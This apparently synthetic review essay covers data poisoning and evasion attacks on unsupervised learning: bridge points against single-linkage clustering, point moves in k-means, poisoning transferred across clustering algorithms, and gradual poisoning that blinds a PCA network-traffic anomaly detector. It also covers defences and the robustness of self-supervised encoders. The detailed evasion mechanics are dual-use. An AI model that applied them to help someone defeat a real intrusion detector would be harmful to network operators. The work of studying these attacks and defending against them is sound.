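Labels restrict what an attacker can do by poisoning training data. An attacker who adds a picture to a classifier's training set usually has to get it labelled too, and a correct label assigns the picture to its class however odd it looks. A clustering algorithm uses only the positions of the points, so if a new point lies in the gap between two groups, nothing in the data shows that it doesn't belong there.

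Unlabelled data are often easy to tamper with as well. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, give the example of malware collected with honeypots, which are machines deliberately left exposed so that malware will infect them. Anyone can send a honeypot a few files. They also point out that clustering has no separate test phase. A classifier learns from one set of files and then sorts others, but a malware analyst usually runs clustering on the same files that need sorting. An added file can therefore change the grouping of files that the attacker never touched.

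### Bridges in single-linkage clustering

Single linkage is especially exposed because it merges groups based only on their closest members. The user picks a cutting distance, and groups farther apart than that stay separate. Suppose points lie at 0, 2, 4, 9, 11 and 13 on a line. Any cutting distance between 2 and 5 gives two groups of three. If an attacker adds points at 5.7 and 7.3, no cutting distance recovers the original groups. A distance above 2 puts all eight points in one cluster, while a distance between 1.7 and 2 puts the four middle points in one cluster and leaves each of the others on its own.

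Biggio and colleagues automated the search for such bridges, assuming an attacker who knows the data, the features and the algorithm. If the algorithm finds k clusters, the attack searches only the k − 1 links that the cut removed, adds the point expected to do the most damage, and repeats. After each addition, the experimenters chose the number of clusters that kept the result closest to the original grouping. A real user doesn't know that grouping, so the damage could be greater in practice.

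The table shows how many pieces the most fragmented original cluster broke into, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the results for the most damaging of three versions of the bridge attack.

| Data | Share of attack points | Random points | Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional artificial data | 20% | 1.15 | 3.85 |
| Malware | 5% | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 1.00 | 34.0 |

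Random points had no effect on the malware and digit clusters on this measure, so the effect of the bridges comes from their position. The attack mostly splits groups instead of mixing them. In the digit test, almost no final cluster contained members of two original ones. The example on the line suggests that this happens because, once bridges join two groups, only a shorter cutting distance can separate them, and that distance also breaks up groups whose points are sparse.

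The malware test added 25 attack points to 475 real samples. The clustering used six features of each sample's web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The attack set these feature values directly, but a real attacker would still have to write a program that produces them.

Biggio and colleagues also describe an attack that hides a malicious sample in an existing cluster. The attacker moves the sample a towards d, the nearest member of the chosen cluster, by at most a distance D:

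a′ = a + min(1, D / ‖d − a‖) · (d − a).

Single linkage needs only one close neighbour to attach a point to a group, so the sample doesn't have to resemble a typical member.

### Moving a single point

*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2020) studies an attack that moves one existing point. Given two clusters, the attack selects the point in the first that is nearest to the centroid of the second. It tries different shifts of that point, reruns the clustering after each one, and looks for the shift that changes the grouping most. The paper uses the term "spill-over samples" for points that change cluster without being moved.

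They proved that k-means can produce spill-over. Suppose that a cluster has n points with mean c, and that the attacker moves one of them, x, exactly onto the other centroid. The other centroid stays where it is, while the first moves away from x by

(c − x) / (n − 1).

If the centroids are at 0 and 10 on a line, the border is at 5. When the first cluster has n = 50 points, moving one of them from 4.9 to 10 shifts its centroid to −0.1 and the border to 4.95. An untouched point at 4.97 then changes cluster. With n = 500, the border moves by only 0.005, so spill-over requires many points very close to the border.

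The experiments used k-means and Ward's method. Ward's method repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the total squared distance from points to their group means. The UCI digits are 8 × 8 pixel images.

| Method | Data | Cluster sizes | Points that changed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | UCI digits, 4 and 1 | 181 and 182 | 24 |
| Ward | UCI digits, 9 and 8 | 164 and 190 | 21 |
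| Ward | MNIST, 4 and 1 | 192 and 208 | 11 |
| Ward | MNIST, 3 and 2 | 176 and 224 | 2 |
| k-means | Wheat seeds, two varieties | 79 and 61 | 2 |
| k-means | Hand postures, two kinds | 209 and 191 | 5 |

The k-means counts include the moved point, so one and four untouched points changed cluster, which is consistent with the formula. The Ward counts appear to include the moved image too, but most are much larger, probably because a single changed merge late in the process can move a whole subgroup into the other cluster. Chhabra and colleagues did not compare their attack with a random move of the same image, which might also regroup some digits if Ward's method is unstable on these data.

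The attack also limits how unusual the moved point may look. About a tenth of the dataset or more must be at least as unusual as that point, by the outlier measure that Chhabra and colleagues use. A filter based on that measure would have to throw out many genuine samples before it removed the moved point.

### What trimming removes

Trimmed k-means is a natural defence against poison that lies far from the clusters. It ignores a fixed share of the points, those farthest from their centroids, whenever it recomputes the centroids. Maurer, Paudice and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization*, generalise the method to other unsupervised models. In its simplest form, their objective sorts the n losses from smallest to largest, ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ₂ ≤ … ≤ ℓₙ, and averages only the smallest fraction ζ of them:

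(1 / ζn) · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_ζn).

In k-means, a point's loss is its squared distance to the nearest centroid. The algorithm alternates between updating the centroids and re-sorting the losses, and neither step can raise the objective.

In one test, Maurer and colleagues mixed 1,000 images of sneakers and 1,000 of trousers from Fashion-MNIST with 250 images from each of the other eight classes, so half of the images were outliers. With ζ = 0.5, their method found one clear centroid for each of the two main classes. The centroids from ordinary k-means blended in boots, sandals and coats.

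The method has three drawbacks. The user has to estimate the share of outliers to choose ζ. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for a single centroid, so no known algorithm does it quickly on large datasets, whereas ordinary k-means with one centroid only has to take the mean. Most importantly here, the theory assumes that the contamination is scattered and doesn't concentrate around any possible set of centroids. Maurer and colleagues contrast this assumption with worst-case adversarial changes.

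An attacker can exploit that assumption. Suppose 100 genuine points lie evenly between 0 and 10, the attacker adds 40 points at 12, and the user trims 40 points, the correct number. Keeping the genuine points gives a centroid at 5 and an average squared distance of 8.3. Keeping the poison and the 60 genuine points above 4 gives a centroid at 9 and an average squared distance of 7.8, so trimming discards the 40 genuine points below 4 instead of the poison. The ordinary mean of all 140 points is 7, which is closer to the genuine centroid.

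Trimming also fails against the single moved point in the k-means proof, because that point ends up exactly on a centroid, where its loss is close to zero.

### Poison that works on several algorithms

An attacker may not know which clustering algorithm the victim uses. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models*, tested whether attacks transfer between k-means, Gaussian mixtures, Ward's method and complete linkage. A Gaussian mixture gives each point a probability of belonging to each of several bell-shaped clusters. Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their farthest members. For each algorithm, they altered 25 images of the UCI digits 1 and 4 until the algorithm put them in the wrong cluster. The other three algorithms also put all of these images in the wrong cluster.

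The noise limit makes this result hard to interpret. Pixels in these images range from 0 to 16, but the attack could add up to 40 to each. The search favours smaller changes, so the actual noise may have been lower, but the limit allows an image to leave the valid range. Chhabra and colleagues describe the test as a worst case and expect less transfer at lower limits. They include no random-noise control. Their attack also adds the same noise to every image altered in one run. If each run altered five images, as in their main experiment, the 25 images for an algorithm contain only five different noise patterns.

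*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer at several budgets. It builds on *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020), which alters existing samples through random variation and selection, without requiring knowledge of the clustering algorithm. That attack is slow because it clusters the whole dataset again for every candidate. Sonic uses a surrogate called FISHDBC, which can update an existing clustering when a few points change, without recalculating most of the distances between points. On 4,000 MNIST digits, Sonic was 27 times as fast as the earlier attack when altering 1% of the images and 8 to 10 times as fast when altering 10%.

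FISHDBC approximates HDBSCAN, a density-based method that forms clusters from dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned as noise. Villani and colleagues applied the poison made with this surrogate to six algorithms and compared each algorithm's clusters before and after poisoning using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The low-budget attack altered 1% of the digits or 5% of the newsgroup posts, changing each feature by at most 0.2. The high-budget attack altered 10% of both datasets, changing each feature by at most 0.5.

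| Target | Digits, low | Digits, high | Newsgroup posts, low | Newsgroup posts, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ward | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The scores for the digits allow a rough estimate of spill-over, the attack's effect on images it did not alter. The dataset had two digits with about 2,000 images each, and the low budget altered 40 images. If all 40 changed cluster and no other image did, the score would be about 0.93. HDBSCAN scored 0.15, so the attack must have caused it to regroup many unaltered images or label them as noise. The high budget altered 400 images. Ward's method scored 0.69, which would result if about 280 of those images changed cluster and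 no others did. The same poison thus affects unaltered images under HDBSCAN, but its effect on the last three algorithms may be confined to the altered images.

The very low scores for DBSCAN and single linkage are less informative because they barely change with the budget. A few bridges may be enough to do all the possible damage to single linkage, as the earlier digit test suggests. But random changes might do the same, and Villani and colleagues don't report that control. They also give every noise point its own label when computing the score, which could lower it for an algorithm that leaves many points unassigned. HDBSCAN's scores do depend on the attack. Its low-budget score on the digits was 0.38 instead of 0.15 when the surrogate was set up to imitate DBSCAN.

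### A traffic detector that learns from its own network

Poisoning can also create a blind spot in an anomaly detector. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities or providers. The detector records the volume of traffic on every link at regular intervals and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the measurements vary most. The first few directions capture ordinary variation, such as the rise and fall of traffic over the day. If P is the matrix whose columns are these retained directions and x is a new measurement with the average subtracted, the detector raises an alarm when

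‖x − PPᵀx‖

exceeds a threshold. The attacker plans to flood part of the network later. While the detector is still collecting training data, they add varying amounts of extra traffic along the same route, so that traffic on that route seems to vary a lot anyway.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose normal traffic has a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The detector retains only the first axis and checks the second. With a threshold of 3, about 0.3% of normal measurements cause false alarms. A flood that adds 8 along the second axis escapes detection less than once in a million times.

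The attacker now makes a share p of the training measurements lie at +10 or −10 on the second axis, equally often, and at zero on the first. The two variances become

9(1 − p) and (1 − p) + 100p.

They are equal at p = 8/108, or about 7.4%. Above that share, the detector retains the second axis and checks only the first, so its blind spot moves from the first axis to the second, where the attacker wants it. If the operator resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 0.3%, the detector misses the same flood 99.7% of the time. If the operator leaves the threshold at 3, about 32% of normal measurements cause an alarm, and the flood causes one no more often than normal traffic does.

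The switch is so abrupt only because the poison lies exactly on one axis. If 3% of the measurements instead lie at (10, 10) or (−10, −10), the retained direction tilts by about 19 degrees. With the threshold again at three standard deviations of normal traffic, the poisoned detector misses a flood of size 8 along the diagonal about 65% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the clean detector. Much less than 7.4% poison can therefore seriously weaken detection.

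An operator who retrains every week could delete all measurements that caused an alarm before retraining, which would keep poison at ±10 out of the training data. A gradual attack avoids deletion by staying just below the current threshold and letting each retraining raise it. In the example with two axes, suppose that 15% of the measurements are poison and that the operator sets the threshold at three standard deviations of the previous week's data along the checked axis. The attacker can place the poison at ±3.0, ±4.4, ±5.9 and ±7.4 in four successive weeks. The variance along the second axis rises to 2.2, 3.8, 6.0 and 9.0, while the variance along the first is 7.65, so the retained axis switches after the fourth week without the poison causing an alarm. The gradual attack needs a larger share of poison, because below about 9.9% the threshold stops rising before the switch happens.

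Rubinstein and colleagues found that retaining more directions didn't protect the detector. Their defence replaces ordinary principal components with a robust estimate of the main directions, which withstood the poisoning much better. One such estimate uses the direction with the largest median absolute deviation, the median distance from the centre, instead of the largest variance. A few extreme values can raise a variance without limit, but they hardly affect a median. With 10% poison at ±10 on the second axis, the ordinary method has already switched axes, while the robust direction tilts by only 13 degrees and the detector still catches the flood more than 99.9% of the time.

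This robustness requires more computing time and data. No direct formula gives the direction with the largest median absolute deviation, so the software has to search for it. On normally distributed data, the measure also needs about 2.7 times as many samples as the standard deviation for the same precision. Nor can the measure distinguish poisoned data from a rare but legitimate pattern. If backups account for a tenth of the measurements, a robust detector may raise false alarms about them.

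The risk extends beyond principal components. According to *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026), unsupervised intrusion detectors, including autoencoders, generally assume completely clean training data, although contamination makes them worse at detecting attacks.

### From supervised intrusion detectors to anomaly detectors

An attacker who can't poison the training data could use a supervised surrogate model to disguise malicious traffic, hoping the traffic also evades an anomaly detector. No one seems to have soundly measured how often this works against an autoencoder or an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to isolate. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on transferable attacks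 against autoencoders, but that doesn't establish whether attacks built on a supervised model also fool them.

The closest recent experiment, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026), covers only supervised models. It used eight attacks to alter malicious records so that a neural network would classify them as normal, then tested the altered records on that network and fourteen other detectors. On average, 41% of the altered records passed as normal. When the test set included them, the share of malicious records detected fell from 97% to 65% for a random forest and from 98% to 87% for LightGBM, another method based on decision trees.

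The 41% overstates the effect of the perturbations, because the detectors already missed 13% of unaltered malicious records on average, and one of the linear models missed 57%. Alatawi also altered summary features of the traffic, such as those derived from packet counts, without building packets that would produce them. An ensemble trained on altered records cut the average success rate to 3%, but its training and test records came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate, so a new attack might succeed more often.

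These rates are weak evidence about anomaly detectors, because classifiers and anomaly detectors draw different borders. Suppose a feature is near 0 in normal traffic and near 6 in known attacks. A classifier might put its border at 3, so an attacker who lowers the feature from 6 to 2.9 gets past it. An anomaly detector trained only on normal traffic might flag anything above 2, so it would still catch the altered traffic. A perturbation can even make an attack easier for an anomaly detector to catch if it combines feature values that never occur together in normal traffic. The classifier may ignore such a combination, while an autoencoder would probably reconstruct it badly.

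## Class imbalance and shifted data in self-supervised training

Unlabelled data can be imbalanced without any attacker. A collection of web photographs contains far more dogs than pangolins, and nobody can balance the classes without knowing what each photograph shows. Omari and colleagues used k-means to argue that models trained without labels are especially sensitive to the sample distribution. If that holds for encoders, imbalanced data should harm self-supervised training more than supervised training. Imbalance does harm several self-supervised objectives, but in the most direct comparison it harmed the supervised networks more. These experiments measure accuracy on unaltered images, so they don't show how vulnerable the encoders are to attack.

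### Objectives that favour equal groups

Many self-supervised methods include a loss term that spreads the vectors out, so that the model doesn't give every image the same vector. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, by Assran and colleagues, shows that several of these terms also favour features that divide the data into groups of roughly equal size.

The preference is easiest to see in MSN, which divides each image's membership among a fixed number of prototypes, much like the centroids of k-means. If p and p⁺ are the memberships of two views of an image and p̄ is the average membership over the batch, the loss is

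average of H(p⁺, p) − λ · H(p̄).

The first term, a cross-entropy, is small when both views clearly belong to the same prototype. The second rewards a high entropy H(p̄), which is greatest when the batch is spread evenly across all prototypes.

Suppose there are ten classes, each with its own prototype. If the classes are equal in size, H(p̄) is ln 10 = 2.30. If one class holds half of the images and the other nine share the rest equally, H(p̄) falls to 1.79. The loss from grouping by class is then 0.51λ higher, so the encoder may reach a lower loss by using a feature that splits the images evenly, such as texture or pose. SwAV, a related method, imposes equal groups as a strict constraint. VICReg, which keeps features varied and uncorrelated, also favors even splits, though it has no explicit prototypes. SimCLR does too under some further assumptions.

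In a small demonstration, Assran and colleagues pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph and made some digits much more common than others. An encoder trained with the usual objective, which favors equal-sized groups, did not capture the digit. When they changed the objective to favor groups in the digits' actual proportions, the encoder captured it.

The main experiment compared encoders trained on ImageNet batches that covered 960 classes with encoders trained on batches that covered only eight classes for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg. It also tested MAE and data2vec, which don't compute anything across the images in a batch. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the batches covered few classes.

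| Method | ImageNet | iNaturalist species | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −10.2 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −13.2 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −12.0 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

MAE and data2vec also learn without labels, so a lack of labels isn't enough to cause the sensitivity. The other three methods mainly got worse at recognising objects and scenes. Their results on two tests of depth perception changed by less than two points.

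The experiment provides limited evidence about the role of the sample distribution. Over the whole of training, each image was equally likely to appear in both conditions, which differed only in which images shared a batch. A batch with two classes is also far more uneven than a random draw from most real collections, and the experiment had no supervised network for comparison.

A second experiment used iNaturalist 2018, which has about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species. Its classes are naturally uneven because some species are much easier to photograph than others. Replacing equal class proportions in the training objective with the true ones raised species accuracy from 29.1% to 32.1%. A generic long-tailed distribution, which requires no knowledge of the classes, raised it to 30.1%. The preference for equal groups therefore does some harm on real uneven data, but much less than the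 two-class batches did. The opposite mismatch was worse. In training on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size, using a long-tailed distribution in the objective cut species accuracy from 41.9% to 22.0%.

### The same uneven data with and without labels

Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) supplied the missing supervised comparison in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*. They made uneven versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in several sizes. In the most uneven versions, the rarest class had one image for every 100 of the most common class in CIFAR-10, and one for every 400 in ImageNet. They paired each uneven dataset with a balanced one of the same size, so a difference in accuracy couldn't come from the amount of data.

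On each dataset they trained a supervised ResNet and a self-supervised one, using SimSiam for CIFAR-10 and MoCo v2 for ImageNet. They then discarded the supervised network's output layer and tested both encoders in the same way, with a linear probe trained on balanced data or by fine-tuning on other datasets. Their measure of harm was

(accuracy after balanced training − accuracy after uneven training) / accuracy after balanced training.

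The self-supervised encoders lost less accuracy to class imbalance than the supervised ones in every configuration, which is the opposite of what the general claim predicts. The test also favours supervised learning, because Liu and colleagues replaced the output layer, which is usually more sensitive to imbalance than the features beneath it. With enough training images, however, the supervised encoders were still more accurate on the original classes, while the self-supervised ones did better on other datasets.

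Liu and colleagues suggest that labels narrow what a network learns from the common classes. Suppose most photographs in a training set show cats or dogs, some plain and some spotted, and a few show leopards. A supervised network can separate the cats from the dogs by face shape, so it does not need to record spots. The set contains so few leopards that the network may simply memorise them. A self-supervised encoder records spots because they vary from one picture to the next, and a probe can later use them to recognise leopards. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified linear model with two common classes and one rare one.

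Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, compared features from self-supervised learning, autoencoders and supervised learning when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. They used synthetic and realistic datasets, including some where they could adjust the size of the shift. The features learned without labels generalised better than the supervised features across a wide range of shifts. Shi and colleagues suggest, much as Liu and colleagues do, that features have to capture more of the input when the training objective is based on the input than when it is based on a label.

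### Pushing apart images of the same class

*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible link between class proportions and attacks. A contrastive encoder pushes each image away from all others in the batch, including images of the same class, because it is trained without class labels. Gupta and colleagues argue that this spreads each class widely across the feature space, leaving many images close to the border of another class, where a small perturbation can push them across.

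They trained ResNet-50 networks with three objectives, using the same number of passes through the data and nearly the same augmentations. The first was cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. The second was supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to pull images of the same class together and push apart only images of different classes. The third was SimCLR. The table gives accuracies before and after AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over five training runs.

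| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class for the supervised contrastive network, but only 1.19 times for SimCLR. The self-supervised network was also the most vulnerable on both datasets, though this result is for a tiny perturbation budget. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and the self-supervised network to 0.0% on CIFAR-10.

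The two contrastive networks differ in which images they push apart, but the supervised one also pulls images of the same class together. Gupta and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the pushing by adding a filter to SimCLR. If two images in a batch already have very similar feature vectors, the filter treats them as members of the same class and stops SimCLR from pushing them apart. With the filter, accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, about half of the way to the supervised contrastive network's accuracy. Because the filter relies on similarity instead of true class, it may also exempt similar images from different classes. A cleaner test would use the true labels to exempt all same-class pairs, and no others, without pulling them together.

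If same-class pairs cause the vulnerability, class imbalance should increase it, because two randomly drawn images are more likely to share a class. That probability is the sum of the squared class shares. For ten equal classes, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one class holds half of the data and the other nine share the rest equally, it is 0.5² + 9 × (1/18)² ≈ 0.28. In a batch of 512, training would push an image from the large class away from about 255 images of its own class, and an image from a small class away from about 28, compared with 51 in the balanced case. The large class should therefore become more vulnerable and the small ones perhaps less vulnerable, unless their lack of training images outweighs this effect.

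Gupta and colleagues did not vary the class shares, so their experiments don't test this prediction, but their results on two datasets weakly support it. CIFAR-100 has 100 equal classes, so only 1% of pairs share a class, compared with 10% in CIFAR-10, and labels should make less difference to a contrastive network. Under AutoAttack, the share of accuracy lost was 11 percentage points larger for SimCLR than for the supervised contrastive network on CIFAR-10, and 3 points larger on CIFAR-100. The gap was also smaller on CIFAR-100 under the other five attacks. However, both networks had less accuracy left to lose on CIFAR-100, which shrinks any difference between them.

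Results on ImageNet suggest that the number of same-class pairs is not the main cause of the robustness gap between self-supervised and supervised models. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so only about 0.1% of pairs share one, and the gap should be small if these pairs were the main cause. Yet under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, the public SimCLR model lost 94% of its accuracy, compared with 79% for a supervised network trained with cross-entropy. These public models also differ in other ways, such as their augmentations and length of training.

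Attacking encoders trained on uneven data would be a more conclusive test. Liu and colleagues' encoders are poorly suited to this because SimSiam doesn't push images apart and, if class sizes fall exponentially, only about 0.3% of pairs share a class even in the most uneven ImageNet dataset. Assran and colleagues' SimCLR encoders are better suited because limiting a batch to eight classes raises the share of same-class pairs from 0.1% to 12.5%. However, both groups tested their encoders on unattacked images.

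### Eight ImageNet models under attack

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, dispute the claim that contrastive learning makes encoders more vulnerable. They attacked one supervised and seven self-supervised models, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Eighteen attacks computed a separate perturbation for each image, and sixteen used a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. Most of the attacks assume a white-box attacker, who can inspect the whole model. The table gives the average share of accuracy lost for seven of the eight models. The results for the eighth, Barlow Twins, are very close to VICReg's.

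| Model | All attacks | Separate perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 46% | 54% | 36% |
| BYOL | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| VICReg | 48% | 54% | 42% |
| SimCLR | 53% | 61% | 44% |
| DINO | 55% | 64% | 44% |
| Supervised | 55% | 59% | 50% |
| SwAV | 57% | 63% | 50% |

In the tests by Çağatan and colleagues, MoCoV3, which is contrastive, was the most robust model overall, while DINO, which pushes no images apart, did worst against separate perturbations. This counts against pushing same-class pairs apart as the main cause. The same study found no meaningful relation between robustness and the distances within and between classes for CIFAR-10, which also counts against the explanation of Gupta and colleagues, because wider classes are its middle step.

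But the table doesn't show that self-supervised models are more robust in general. Against perturbations computed separately for each image, the supervised model lost less accuracy than SimCLR, DINO and SwAV. SimCLR's better overall average comes entirely from the universal perturbations. The averages also give equal weight to attacks of very different strength. Changing a single pixel barely affected any model, while one of the optimisation-based attacks reduced all eight models' accuracy to zero.

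The two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Çağatan and colleagues don't state the pixel scale, but their fast-gradient-sign results for SimCLR are within 0.1 points of those of Gupta and colleagues. Their perturbation budgets were therefore probably 0.25/255 and 1/255. At the smaller budget, the supervised model kept about 38% accuracy in both studies, and SimCLR kept about 24%.

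The two studies got different results with projected gradient descent. After 40 steps at the smaller budget, SimCLR's accuracy was 10.9% in Gupta and colleagues' tests but 26.8% in Çağatan and colleagues'. The second figure is higher than SimCLR's accuracy after a single step, although an iterated attack should do at least as much damage. Çağatan and colleagues probably used a step size unsuited to such a small budget, which would make Gupta and colleagues' result more reliable. With a budget of one grey level, the attack worked well in both studies, and every model's accuracy fell below 2% in Çağatan and colleagues' tests. As in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's tests, differences between encoders mostly disappear when the attack is strong enough.

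Çağatan and colleagues credit MoCoV3's robustness to parts of its design. The three versions of the method they compared lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy, in order of release. The second version added a nonlinear projector and stronger augmentation. The third added larger batches and a prediction head, a small network that predicts one view's features from the other's. They also credit the momentum encoder, but the first version had one too and was by far the most vulnerable. The prediction head is the most plausible of these candidates, because SimCLR has a nonlinear projector and still did worse than MoCoV3, while BYOL, which also has a prediction head, was the second most robust. Batch size seems to matter little, because BYOL models trained with batches of 128 and 512 lost 57% and 56% under separate perturbations. These comparisons are not controlled, since the public models differ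 in several respects at once.

Architecture can reverse the ranking of DINO and MoCoV3. DINO lost less than MoCoV3 when both were large vision transformers (42% versus 51%), but more when both were ResNets (55% versus 46%). Gupta and colleagues had tested MoCoV3 only as a transformer, where it was more vulnerable than a supervised network, so the difference in architecture explains part of the apparent conflict.

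### Fine-tuning, segmentation and detection

The models' ranking on ImageNet largely persisted with linear probes on other image datasets, where MoCoV3 lost 51% of its accuracy and the supervised model 60%. For separate perturbations, the rank correlation between losses on ImageNet and on the new datasets fell from 0.79 with linear probes to 0.12 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably overwrites some of the features that distinguish the models. Under a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, the supervised model lost 53% of its accuracy with a linear probe, the least of the eight models, and 35% after fine-tuning, the most. SwAV's loss fell from 79% to 17%.

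The output layer may also play a part. Çağatan and colleagues compared how far an attack rotated the class scores with how far it rotated the features they were computed from. Among models with linear probes, those whose scores rotated more relative to their features tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that a linear layer on top of a fixed encoder can amplify the disturbance. The relation was much weaker after fine-tuning. With only eight models, this evidence is tentative at best.

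Vulnerability to universal perturbations was more persistent. Its rank correlation with the ImageNet results was 0.88 even after fine-tuning. An attacker who applies the same perturbation to every image may therefore still benefit from knowing how the original encoder was trained.

For segmentation on Pascal VOC photographs with the encoder frozen, all eight models lost between 73% and 78% of their score, averaged over seven attacks. Çağatan and colleagues infer that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers, which every model learned with labels. The choice of attacks could also explain why the losses were so similar. Two of the attacks left every model with a score below 1 out of 100, and a third barely harmed any of them, so much of the average could not reflect differences between encoders.

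The results for object detection are less uniform, and the advantage of self-supervised training disappeared in one of the two tests. On a pedestrian dataset, with frozen encoders, the supervised model lost 79%, in the middle of a range from 75% to 85%. On the larger COCO dataset, the supervised model lost 67%, the most of any model, and Barlow Twins lost 50%.

### Robustness with labels also depends on the data

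The robustness of supervised models also depends on the input distribution. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 without changing what they show, then trained supervised networks on each version and tested them on the same version.

For CIFAR-10 they increased the saturation, which here means pushing every colour value x towards 0 or 1:

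x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Pixel values stay the same at p = 2, but at p = 8 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.17. For MNIST, the edges of the digits were blurred, which has the opposite effect because it adds intermediate greys. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks on clean images and of adversarially trained networks under projected gradient descent attacks. The attacks use ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

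| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, while accuracy under attack changes by 15 points on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. A one-dimensional example shows how one can change without the other. If class A lies at 0.45 and class B at 0.55, a classifier can tell them apart perfectly, but an attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.1 can turn either into the other. If the scale is stretched so that A lies at 0.2 and B at 0.8, the same attacker fails. Stretching loses no information, so the best possible clean accuracy stays the same, but the budget is fixed in pixel units and now covers a smaller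 part of the distance between the classes.

The distance between classes doesn't fully explain how well a network withstands attack. Ding and colleagues shrank the contrast of the black-and-white digits until their classes were as close together as those of a blurred version. The network trained on the shrunken digits kept 98.5% of its predictions under attack, compared with 89.6% for the blurred ones. Letting the attacker push pixels below black or above white made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that values near 0 or 1 help by leaving the attacker less room. On CIFAR-10, more training data kept raising accuracy under attack, but enlarging the network soon stopped helping. On MNIST, neither helped beyond a certain point.

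When Ding and colleagues lightened or darkened the CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary networks kept nearly the same accuracy on clean images, but the robustness of adversarially trained networks varied widely. A network's robustness on one set of photographs may therefore not carry over to photographs from a different camera, even after retraining.

Ding and colleagues changed the pixel values but not the class proportions, and they trained no self-supervised networks. Their results show that when an unsupervised model's robustness changes with its training data, the lack of labels isn't necessarily the reason, but they can't show whether labels make robustness more or less sensitive to the data.
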